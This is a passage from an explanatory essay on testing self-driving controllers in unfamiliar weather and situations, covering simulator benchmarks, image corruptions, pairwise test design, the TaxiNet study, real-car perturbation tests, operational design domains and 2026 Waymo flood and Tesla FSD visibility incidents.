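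The NoCrash benchmark did not stay difficult for long. In 2021, *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* described its agent's control on it as almost perfect, although the best version relied on a low-dimensional description of the scene and did better without the image.

The dominant closed-loop benchmark is now Bench2Drive, which also runs in CARLA. According to *BLUE* (2026), its 220 test routes cover 44 kinds of traffic scenario, 23 weathers and 12 towns. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the same numbers of scenarios, weathers and towns for Bench2Drive's official training set, which suggests that the benchmark holds out none of them for testing. It covers a far wider range of conditions than the 2017 test, but a high score mainly shows that a controller can drive in the conditions it trained in.

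### Altered images

A different line of testing starts from recorded images and changes their appearance. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, applied blurring, brightness changes, synthetic rain and fog and other effects to road images from a Udacity competition. Nobody had to label the new images, because adding rain to a picture should barely change the correct steering angle. If *θ̂* is the human driver's angle and *θ*ₜ the network's angle on the altered image, the test counts an error when

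$$(\hat\theta - \theta_t)^2 > \lambda\,\text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$$

where MSE_orig is the network's mean squared error on the original images. The main results use λ = 5. For a network with a usual error of 0.06, an altered image then counts as a failure only if the steering is off by nearly 14 degrees, on the paper's scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees.

Even with this lenient rule, three leading networks from the competition made 741 errors in synthetic rain and 4,448 in synthetic fog. Rambo made 4,112 of the fog errors but only 27 of the rain errors, while Chauffeur made 650 of the rain errors. A developer who tested only one network, or only one kind of weather, would have had a very different impression of the danger.

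Retraining a third network, Epoch, on some of the altered images reduced its mean squared error in fog from 0.18 to 0.10 and in rain from 0.13 to 0.07. However, the same filters added the rain and fog to both the test images and the new training images. The improvement therefore shows that the network learned to handle those filters, but not that it can handle real rain or fog.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made this kind of test more systematic in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Their benchmark for image classifiers, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions, including snow, frost, fog and motion blur, at five levels of severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions, partly because earlier work had found that networks trained on one type of blur don't necessarily perform well on another.

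They also separate a network's accuracy on corrupted images from the amount it loses. If *E*ₛ,꜀ is the error rate for corruption *c* at severity *s*, the corruption error compares a network *f* with an older network, AlexNet:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

A relative version of the corruption error first subtracts each network's error on clean images. Suppose the old network's error rises from 40% on clean images to 80% in fog, and the new one's from 20% to 60%. The corruption error is 0.75, which looks like progress in fog. The relative version is 1, because both networks' error rose by 40 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich found roughly this pattern between AlexNet and the newer, much more accurate ResNet networks, which did better in bad conditions mainly because they did better everywhere.

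For driving, developers need both the error in fog, to decide whether the car should drive in fog, and the increase in error, to judge whether foggy training data is likely to help.

### Choosing what to change

The cleanest way to test a controller in unfamiliar weather is to leave a condition out of training completely, but it is easy to leave it out only partly. Soft rain at sunset is a weak test for a controller that has trained in both rain and sunset. Results in the held-out condition can also influence which controller is chosen. Codevilla and colleagues trained their network five times and reported the best of the five on the original CARLA test. If five equally good controllers each complete 80% of trips in the long run and drive 100 test trips, the best of them will score about 85% on average, by luck alone. A developer who picks the top scorer therefore needs new trips to measure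 how good it is.

Changing one factor at a time makes a failure easier to explain. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) trains a controller in two CARLA towns and tests it in two others, always at clear noon and without other traffic. Any drop in performance must then come from the change of towns, and the paper limits its claims to that setting. But such a test can't reveal a problem that arises only when two factors change together.

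Pairing each altered drive with an ordinary one on the same street, as with the repainted street scenes in the previous section, keeps differences between streets from being mistaken for effects of the alteration. It also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a controller completes 80 of 100 ordinary routes and 60 of 100 altered ones. If the two sets of routes are unrelated, the standard error of the 20-point difference is 6.3 points. If the routes are paired, and the controller fails 22 of them only in altered form and 2 only in ordinary form, the standard error falls to 4.5 points, because routes that are hard in either form no longer add noise to the comparison.

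Testing each condition at several severities shows where the controller begins to fail. A controller that fails in heavy rain may still be usable in drizzle, but a developer who tests only heavy rain won't find out. Milder conditions aren't always easier, though. In the real-car study described below, some camera disturbances caused their largest steering errors at a middle severity.

The evaluation should then report results separately for each condition. For example, the noon-trained dropout controller's overall safety of 0.58 did not show that it failed completely in the rain.

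### Counting the combinations

In 2017, CARLA offered two kinds of lighting and nine kinds of weather, which made 18 combinations. A test that varies weather (dry, rain, snow), light (day, dusk, night), road (straight, junction, roundabout) and traffic (none, light, heavy) has 3⁴ = 81 combinations. If each combination needs 738 drives, as under the sample-size bound in the clear-noon study, the whole test takes nearly 60,000 drives.

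Pairwise testing asks only that every pair of values occurs together somewhere. Nine tests are enough:

| Test | Weather | Light | Road | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Straight | None |
| 2 | Dry | Dusk | Junction | Light |
| 3 | Dry | Night | Roundabout | Heavy |
| 4 | Rain | Day | Junction | Heavy |
| 5 | Rain | Dusk | Roundabout | None |
| 6 | Rain | Night | Straight | Light |
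| 7 | Snow | Day | Roundabout | Light |
| 8 | Snow | Dusk | Straight | Heavy |
| 9 | Snow | Night | Junction | None |

The four factors form six pairs of factors, each with nine pairs of values, so there are 54 pairs of values to cover. A single test covers six of them, so at least nine tests are needed. The five factors in Mallak and Maalouf's study have 96 combinations, but 12 tests could cover every pair of values, including unlikely ones such as snow in summer.

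The nine tests miss most combinations of three or more values, covering only 36 of the example's 108 triples. In these tests, rain at night occurs only on a straight road, so a controller that fails when headlights glare off a wet roundabout at night would pass every test. Covering every triple takes at least 27 tests, a third of the full set.

Pairwise tests are also better for finding failures than for identifying their causes. If the controller fails test 6, the cause could be rain, darkness or the two together, so the developer has to run further tests that change one factor at a time.

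Any such list of conditions assumes that someone has chosen the right values to test. An evaluation can test every combination of those values and still miss a hazard confined to one short stretch of road.

### Searching for failures

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used a program to choose the test conditions for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from a camera on the right wing, and an ordinary control program steers. The team members who ran the tests didn't know which images Boeing had used for training, so they couldn't target known gaps in the training data.

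In a flight simulator, the program varied the time of day, cloud type, amount of rain, and the aircraft's starting position and direction. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 metres of the centre line in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. It did this in only 55% of more than 4,000 runs, and in 9% it left the runway.

When the team plotted the results against each factor, they found that the effect of cloud depended on the time of day. At 8 a.m. the system did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 p.m. it did worse under the clear sky. Brightness couldn't explain the afternoon result, because a cloudless afternoon gives a bright, sharp picture of the runway. The team noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon, and that clouds made it faint. When they repeated the clear-sky runs with shadows switched off in the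 simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

A test that changed one factor at a time could have missed this problem. If it started from a clear morning, there would be no shadow in the picture for added cloud to remove. The nine-test design would have included a clear afternoon, but it might well have missed TaxiNet's other main weakness. Between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, another runway crosses it and interrupts the markings, and there the aircraft veered off completely. Nine runs starting at random points along the 2,000 metres used in the test would all miss that stretch about half the time.

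The team then retrained the network on the same number of images, drawn from the full range of conditions. The share of successful runs rose to 82%, and performance became consistent through the day. Another version with extra emphasis on the crossing and the start of the runway reached 86% but did worse elsewhere on the runway.

Adding images of the failure could lower the network's overall success rate. When the team continued training the network that had succeeded 82% of the time with 20% more images, all from the crossing, its success rate fell to 73%. The same number of extra images from the full range raised it to 85%. Concentrating on one failure apparently made the network worse in conditions it had already mastered, so a developer has to repeat the whole test after every fix.

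The tests after retraining used the same range of conditions as the new training images. The rise from 55% to 86% therefore shows the value of covering known conditions, but we can't infer from it how TaxiNet would perform outside that range, such as on a snow-covered runway. A system that fails 14% of runs is also far from fit for use, as Fremont and colleagues say.

### Familiar weather, unfamiliar obstacles

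*Fail2Drive* (April 2026) applies the paired design to the traffic situation. Its 200 routes form 100 pairs, and the altered routes contain 17 new kinds of scenario, such as animals crossing the road, badly parked cars and construction sites with missing signs. Weather isn't one of the changes. Developers may pretrain on outside data but may not train on the benchmark's routes, scenarios or objects.

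Across seven learned controllers, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms, or about 15 percentage points, from the ordinary routes to the altered ones. A rule-based expert with access to the simulator's internal data completed 95% of the altered routes, so they were nearly all solvable.

Relative changes can mislead when the starting score is low. On routes that required steering round an unfamiliar obstacle, the combined score (the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate) of a controller called UniAD rose by 84%, but only from about 7 to 13 out of 100.

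The worst results came from situations that required a new kind of behaviour. On some routes, trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, and the car had to stop and wait a minute for the simulator to remove them. The combined score of PlanT 2.0, which receives the exact position of every object, fell by 69.5%. On other routes, a large wall stood across the road, usually printed with a life-size picture of a road. The scores of the four strongest controllers all fell from around 100 to zero. One of them was TransFuser++, which has cameras and a laser scanner that measures the distance to a wall regardless of what is printed on it.

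The construction-site tests suggest that these controllers had learned to react to warning signs or traffic cones rather than to the obstacle itself. Removing the main warning sign reduced TransFuser++'s score from 33 to zero, and removing the traffic cones reduced PlanT 2.0's from 100 to zero, though the site still blocked the lane in both cases. Relying on these cues is a shortcut of the kind described earlier, since a sign or a row of cones always accompanies the obstacle in ordinary CARLA scenarios.

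Results on the blocked roads are harder to interpret. Their paired ordinary routes contain no obstacle, so the blocked versions add both an unfamiliar object and the need to wait for it, which the car's training never required. In one example, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to continue at full speed, so better vision wouldn't have helped. A third version of each route, with an obstacle the car could pass, would separate the two problems.

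Adding rain, snow and darkness to the recordings for a noon-trained controller would not fix any of these failures. A benchmark needs to cover a range of situations as well as weather, and one with 23 kinds of weather can still include only a narrow range of situations.

### Seventy-two disturbances and a real car

Most of these tests use recordings or simulators. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, applied the same disturbances to a car on a public street. They collected 72 ways of degrading camera images or laser scans, including snow, glare, blur and sensor noise, and tested them first on recordings, then on data replayed on the car's own computers, and finally on the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat driving at 20 km/h.

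The camera tests used a network modelled on DAVE-2. The street was 450 metres long, with three curves, parked cars and no lane markings. On recordings, the team measured how much each disturbance changed the network's steering compared with the undisturbed image.

The second stage eliminated five disturbances because they took too long to apply. Each had to take less than 33 milliseconds per camera image to keep up with the car. The five included two important ones, simulated fog at 288 milliseconds and simulated rain at 40, so the road test of camera disturbances did not include either.

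Larger errors on recordings tended to go with more failures on the road, but the rank correlation was a moderate 0.56, where 1 would mean identical orderings. None of the five most harmful cases on recordings was among the five most harmful on the road. Simulated raindrops on the lens produced an average error of 0.80 on recordings, yet the car completed its route even with the strongest version. An effect like frosted glass produced an average error of only 0.23, but the car swung off course at all three higher severities.

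Several things could explain the mismatch. An average over 3,840 images gives the same weight to an error on a straight stretch, where the car has room to correct it, as to an error beside a parked car, and the road failures clustered at a few places along the street. The average also doesn't distinguish errors that alternate between left and right from errors that always push the same way, which carry the car steadily towards the kerb. A single sharp error can matter more than the average. Nearly every camera disturbance, including some with tiny average errors, caused at least one steering change of about a sixth of a turn of the wheel. Errors can also compound on the road but not in a recording.

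The laser-based system showed a similar gap between detection and driving. One kind of noise left 96% of the detected objects in place, but the car still failed at every severity. During real drives, parked cars briefly vanished from the list of detected objects, which could disrupt the planner even though the average detection rate stayed high.

I give more weight to the correlation than to the lack of overlap between the two top-five lists. The study included 119 road runs with disturbances, about one for each combination of disturbance and severity. A failure rate based on one run is either zero or 100%, which means many cases must tie for the top places.

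The team also fine-tuned the camera network on a mixture of the original images and disturbed copies of them, then drove both versions in real adverse conditions. They made three runs in each, and these are the numbers completed:

| Condition | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
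| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the four difficult conditions, the fine-tuned network completed all 12 runs, while the original completed only one. The fine-tuned network also stayed closer to the normal path in ordinary weather. These results are much stronger evidence than the improvement in *DeepTest*, because the network was trained on artificial disturbances but tested in real conditions.

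The evidence still comes from one street, and both networks had trained on it. Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. A test on a street that neither network had seen would be the most useful addition.

### How far does simulated weather stand in for real weather?

The original network coped with the strongest simulated raindrops but failed all three runs with real ones. The routes differed somewhat, since the runs in real weather covered the whole street and those with simulated drops covered only part of it. Even so, a developer who relied on the simulated test would have approved a network that couldn't finish the street on a wet day.

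Different simulations of the same weather can also give different results. Lambertenghi and colleagues tried three versions of fog on recorded laser scans. On average, 95% of detections remained under one physics-based version, 88% under another, and 77% under a simpler approximation that the team had written to run faster. The severity settings may not correspond across versions, which is part of the problem, because a setting such as "fog, level 3" is defined only within the program that generates it.

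*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) makes the same criticism of test facilities that produce artificial rain. It argues that the device's setting isn't enough, and that testers should compare the artificial rain's intensity, drop size, drop speed and spatial distribution with those of real rain. They should then check that recognition gets worse in the same way in both. Even a simple check is worthwhile, since the flight simulator in the TaxiNet study didn't seem to draw any rain until the setting reached about 25%.

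Like CARLA's weather settings, a rain filter on a recorded image changes only the scene's appearance, not the tyres' grip on the road. This limitation matters little for a network that only steers at 20 km/h, but a great deal for one that also chooses its speed.

Simulated weather seems more trustworthy for training than for measurement. In the fine-tuning experiment, crude disturbances were enough to prepare the network for real glare and mud, much as domain randomisation works with unrealistic scenes. Measurement is far more demanding because the simulated effect must be as harmful as the real one. A failure in simulated rain is a good reason to investigate, but a pass is weak evidence that the car can drive in real rain.

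### When developers train towards the test

A fixed test also becomes less informative as developers adapt to it, even if nobody cheats. If a team tries 50 designs and keeps the one with the best benchmark score, the benchmark has become part of the training process, and its conditions are no longer entirely new to the controller.

Developers can end up tuning their models to a benchmark's scoring rules as well. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Bench2Drive's score for passenger comfort mostly measured how long a car stood still. Across eight models, the correlation between comfort and time spent stationary was 0.97, and it dropped to 0.06 with a corrected score based on distance travelled. A team that selected models for comfort under the old rule would have rewarded the same fault that left some of Codevilla and colleagues' cars unable to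 set off.

*Fail2Drive* sensibly bans training on its scenarios, but its routes and tools are public, and *BLUE* had already reported results on it by June 2026. Over time, developers will learn which obstacles to expect. Even if they follow the rules, they could end up with controllers that recognise hay bales and printed walls but not other unusual objects.

Keeping some test conditions secret would make it harder for teams to tune their controllers to the test, provided that the organisers limit how often each team can submit. Replacing the conditions regularly would help more. A simpler option for weather is for a team to stop updating its controller in autumn, before the first snow, and record how it performs in winter with a safety driver at the wheel.

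## How do driverless car operators handle weather beyond what they have tested?

A driverless taxi has no safety driver to take over when it first encounters snow, and the uncertainty alarms covered earlier are too unreliable to replace one. Operators therefore also decide in advance where, when and in what weather the car may drive, a safeguard that doesn't depend on the controller detecting unfamiliar inputs. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain, or ODD.

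### Writing the limits down

The standard J3016, from the engineering association SAE International, defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions a driving system is designed to operate in, including any restrictions on environment, place and time of day. The standard also defines levels of driving automation, which differ in who takes over when conditions leave the ODD. At level 2, a human supervises the whole time. At level 3, the car drives itself inside its ODD, and a human has to take over when prompted. A level 4 car has to reach a safe state by itself.

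ISO 34503, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2023, gives developers a shared vocabulary for describing an ODD. Its main headings are scenery (such as the type of road), environmental conditions (such as rain, light and airborne dust) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). The aim is to replace phrases like "good weather" with conditions that someone can measure. For the steering network trained only at clear noon, a cautious ODD might be:

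- marked city streets with a speed limit of 30 mph or less
- a dry road, with no rain, snow or fog
- the sun at least 40 degrees above the horizon
- visibility of at least one kilometre

Two conditions can do more harm together than separately, so an operator may also need a conditional rule, such as a lower rainfall limit at night. A document that lists the allowed conditions is safer than one that lists only the forbidden ones, because any condition left off the list, such as standing water, is forbidden by default. The car or its operator still has to find out that there is water on the road.

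An ODD also differs from a training distribution. The example ODD above would allow the painted walls and hay bales from *Fail2Drive*, which can appear in perfect weather. An ODD therefore protects a car only from unfamiliar conditions that someone can name in advance and detect in time.

### Known and unknown hazards

Another standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers harm that a car can do when no part of it has broken, a subject it calls the safety of the intended functionality. For example, a working camera facing a low sun may miss a parked truck. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers can test a known hazardous scenario directly, then improve the system or exclude the scenario from its ODD. Because they can't write tests for unknown hazardous scenarios, they have to search for them with varied driving and simulation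 until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

A formula from statistics, the Good–Turing estimate, shows what such an argument could look like. If a log contains *N* hazardous encounters, and *N*₁ kinds of hazard appear in it exactly once, then

$$P(\text{next encounter is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

If a log contains 1,000 encounters and 30 kinds appear only once, about 3% of future encounters should be of a kind not in the log. This estimate assumes that future driving resembles past driving, so a log from a dry summer can give a low figure that doesn't apply to the first winter storm. Covariate shift causes the same problem for a controller's training risk.

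### Waymo's preparations for snow

*Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, extends its service to new weather. Waymo wrote it partly for future customers, and it gives no failure rates.

Waymo began by collecting data in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada, where its cars drove tens of thousands of miles in snow. It treats snow as a range of conditions, from a light dusting to a whiteout and from slush to ice. The cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, with heaters and an automatic cleaning system to keep the sensors clear. According to Waymo, the software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and ordinary road. When a car detects less grip, it adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking, and it can share its measurements with other Waymo cars in the city.

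Measuring grip is a sensible response to the earlier problem of ice that looks like water, but a car can measure grip only once its wheels are on the ice. Sharing the measurement therefore helps later cars more than the first one to reach the ice.

Waymo then tests the system on real roads, on closed courses where it can make a car lose traction on ice, and in simulation. Simulation lets the team work on snow all year and prepare for rare events such as the snowfall in New Orleans the winter before the post was published. Once the system passes the company's safety review, Waymo expands the service with guidelines about when cars may operate in local conditions. The post doesn't give those guidelines, so readers can't tell whether a city's approved winter weather includes blizzards or only light snow.

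Tens of thousands of miles of driving can supply plenty of varied images, but that is too few miles to measure safety. If a car drove 50,000 snowy miles without a crash, and the risk was the same on every mile, that would show with 95% confidence only that crashes happen less than once in about 17,000 miles. Showing a rate below one crash in 500,000 miles would take about 1.5 million crash-free miles. Most of the evidence about rare events in snow therefore has to come from closed courses and simulation, despite the limits of simulated weather.

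### Floods in 2026

Waymo's experience with floods shows what can go wrong at the edge of an operational design domain (ODD). The company already knew flooding was a hazard in December 2025, when it paused its San Francisco service. Its notice to customers, quoted in KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*, cited a flash flood warning from the National Weather Service.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, and the water swept it into a creek, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo recalled the software in all 3,791 vehicles capable of driverless operation. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration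 that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop when they detected a flooded lane they might not be able to cross. Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank.

Waymo first shrank the ODD. On the day of the incident, it added weather-related restrictions and changed its maps to keep cars away from faster roads with a high risk of flooding. Using both makes sense because the same storm can leave a hill merely wet and flood an underpass. Three weeks later, in a letter titled *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA said the permanent remedy was still under development and asked Waymo for an amended report.

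On 20 May, a month after the restrictions had reached the whole fleet, another empty car drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes footage of a Waymo car there in water almost up to its headlights. The restrictions concerned faster roads, so this street may have remained open to the cars, which would be a gap in the written ODD. Alternatively, the weather rules may have taken effect too late, which would be a failure to detect that conditions were outside the ODD.

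### The Bay Area pause of 18 November

In November, some cars failed in the opposite way by stopping where other drivers could still get through. At about 10:20 a.m. on 18 November, during a severe storm, a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street in San Francisco. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, reports that it blocked one of the few lanes still passable. Around the same time, a passenger elsewhere posted that he had been in a Waymo for an hour and a half and that it had pulled over about ten times.

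Waymo paused its robotaxi service across the Bay Area during a storm, telling riders shortly after 11 a.m., "We've paused for now due to weather" (Focal News, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets*, 2026). The company told reporters that it had tracked the storm for hours and scaled back its operations before stopping completely. In *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, written for Engadget, Campbell (2026) reports that the pause came after several cars had caused traffic jams because they couldn't navigate the flooded streets. The two accounts are compatible, since Waymo could have reduced its fleet early and still left too many cars on the road.

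Operators can detect that weather is about to leave an ODD in several ways. Forecasts and official warnings come early but cover a wide area. A car's own sensors give local information, but often only once the car has reached the problem. Reports from other cars fall between these two in timing and coverage. On 18 November the passenger's car was repeatedly meeting floods well before the pause. Ten stops on one trip would be a strong signal if the operator counted such stops across the fleet, even if each looked minor by itself. Whether Waymo used such a count isn't public.

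Pausing service also takes time. If some trips last 40 minutes and the drive to a depot takes another 20, the operator has to stop accepting passengers an hour before conditions become too bad.

Waymo acted much earlier for the next storm, announcing on Sunday 22 November that service would stop at 4 a.m. on Monday. Its reasons, quoted in ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026), were forecasts of a severe storm, exceptionally high tides and public safety advisories. An early pause avoids stranding cars, but passengers also lose rides during hours when the streets may be dry. This was Thanksgiving week, so the loss of service wasn't trivial, although city officials had already asked people to avoid nonessential travel.

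### When the car has to stop by itself

If conditions leave the ODD during a trip, a level 4 car has to reach what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the car can't or shouldn't continue. Pulling into a parking space is a good way to reach it. Stopping in the lane is riskier but may be the only option if the sensors have failed.

The risk of stopping depends on where the car stops and what other drivers do. The San Francisco Chronicle, quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026), reported that drivers on Oak Street had to steer into deeper water to get around a stationary Waymo. Stopping may have been safer for the Waymo, but it made the road more dangerous for everyone else. A planner that compares only the car's chances of crossing the water and of stopping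 safely will leave out this risk to others.

Many operators also have remote staff who can advise or move a stopped car. In another incident the Chronicle described, a Waymo stopped on Fell Street, and the passenger's call passed through three specialists. It took half an hour to get the car into the right-hand lane. This help can work for one car, but a storm affects many cars at once. If 100 cars each need half an hour from one staff member, a team of 20 needs two and a half hours to clear them all.

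Waymo had already met this problem without flooding. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, its cars requested human confirmation before crossing junctions where the traffic lights were out. Hundreds of requests overwhelmed the system, and about 1,600 cars stalled. A test of a single car at a junction without working lights would probably have found nothing wrong. The evaluation has to account for the number of cars needing help at once, as well as the weather.

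It is unclear why cars stopped beside passable lanes when the November storm flooded streets. They may have been unable to judge the water's depth, since cameras and lidar mostly detect the surface. Or a cautious rule, perhaps one that Waymo tightened after the spring, may have kept them out of any water that could be deep. A shortage of flooded streets in the training data could also have contributed.

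### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, raises the same issue with a human driver in the car. It is a level 2 system, which means it steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. The driver is a safeguard only if they notice the danger or the car warns them in time.

On 17 October 2024, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation into crashes involving Tesla's FSD in poor visibility, covering an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024), the opening document, cites crash reports from manufacturers as the reason. There were four such crashes at that point, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. The agency described these conditions as fairly common in a letter to Tesla the following month, *Information Request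 ID PE24031-01* (NHTSA, 2024).

The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. This is the second stage of a US defect investigation and can lead to a recall, but it isn't a finding that a defect exists. By then the agency had linked nine incidents to the possible problem, including one fatal crash and two with injuries, and was examining six more, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, the agency asked Tesla more questions about whether FSD can detect poor visibility and alert the driver early enough.

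More is known about the possible causes here than in the Bay Area case. Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021, and added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. The agency is concerned that this software may miss poor visibility or fail to warn the driver properly. In several crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The camera-only design is a plausible contributor, since radar can detect a vehicle through fog or dust and isn't dazzled by low sun. But sensor limits can't fully explain the problem if the car also fails to warn the driver about them. An image that glare has turned mostly white is easy to recognise as useless, even though the truck behind the glare can't be recovered from it. Tesla's own analysis suggested that an update to the detection software might have made a difference in three of the incidents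 if it had been installed at the time. This points to software as a factor in those three, but the analysis comes from the company under investigation.

A useful alert also has to respond to fog itself, well before any obstacle is visible. At 60 mph, a car covers about 27 metres a second, so if fog limits the view to 50 metres, a stationary vehicle comes into sight less than two seconds before impact.

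### Telling the causes apart

A car that drives into water, or into a vehicle hidden by dust, may have failed at any of several stages. From the pavement these failures look the same, but the car's recorded data could distinguish them:

| Failure | What the recorded data would show | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | No usable trace of the hazard in the sensor data | Another sensor or a narrower ODD |
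| Recognition | The hazard is visible in the sensor data, but the software doesn't identify it | More training examples |
| Decision | The software identifies the hazard, but the car continues | A different rule, or new demonstrations for a learned planner |

In San Antonio, the car detected the water but continued at reduced speed, which was the wrong decision. The software may also have underestimated the depth, a recognition failure that the phrase "potentially untraversable" leaves open. In the Tesla crashes, FSD never detected a lead vehicle, which suggests a problem with sensing or recognition. Neither company has published its training data, so outsiders can't check how many floods or dust clouds it contains.

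Even a company's own report can leave the cause of a failure unclear. In July 2026 Waymo recalled software that could let its cars drive at speed into construction zones on freeways. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. A bad decision calls for a different repair than a failure of recognition.

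A developer with the recordings can often tell whether recognition or planning failed. If the system has separate recognition and planning software, the developer can correct the recognised scene by hand, marking the water and its true depth, and run the planner again. If the simulated car now stops, recognition was at fault; otherwise, the planner needs changing. A single end-to-end network has no intermediate scene to correct, so the developer would have to retrain it with recordings of floods and test it on a flooded street that wasn't among them.
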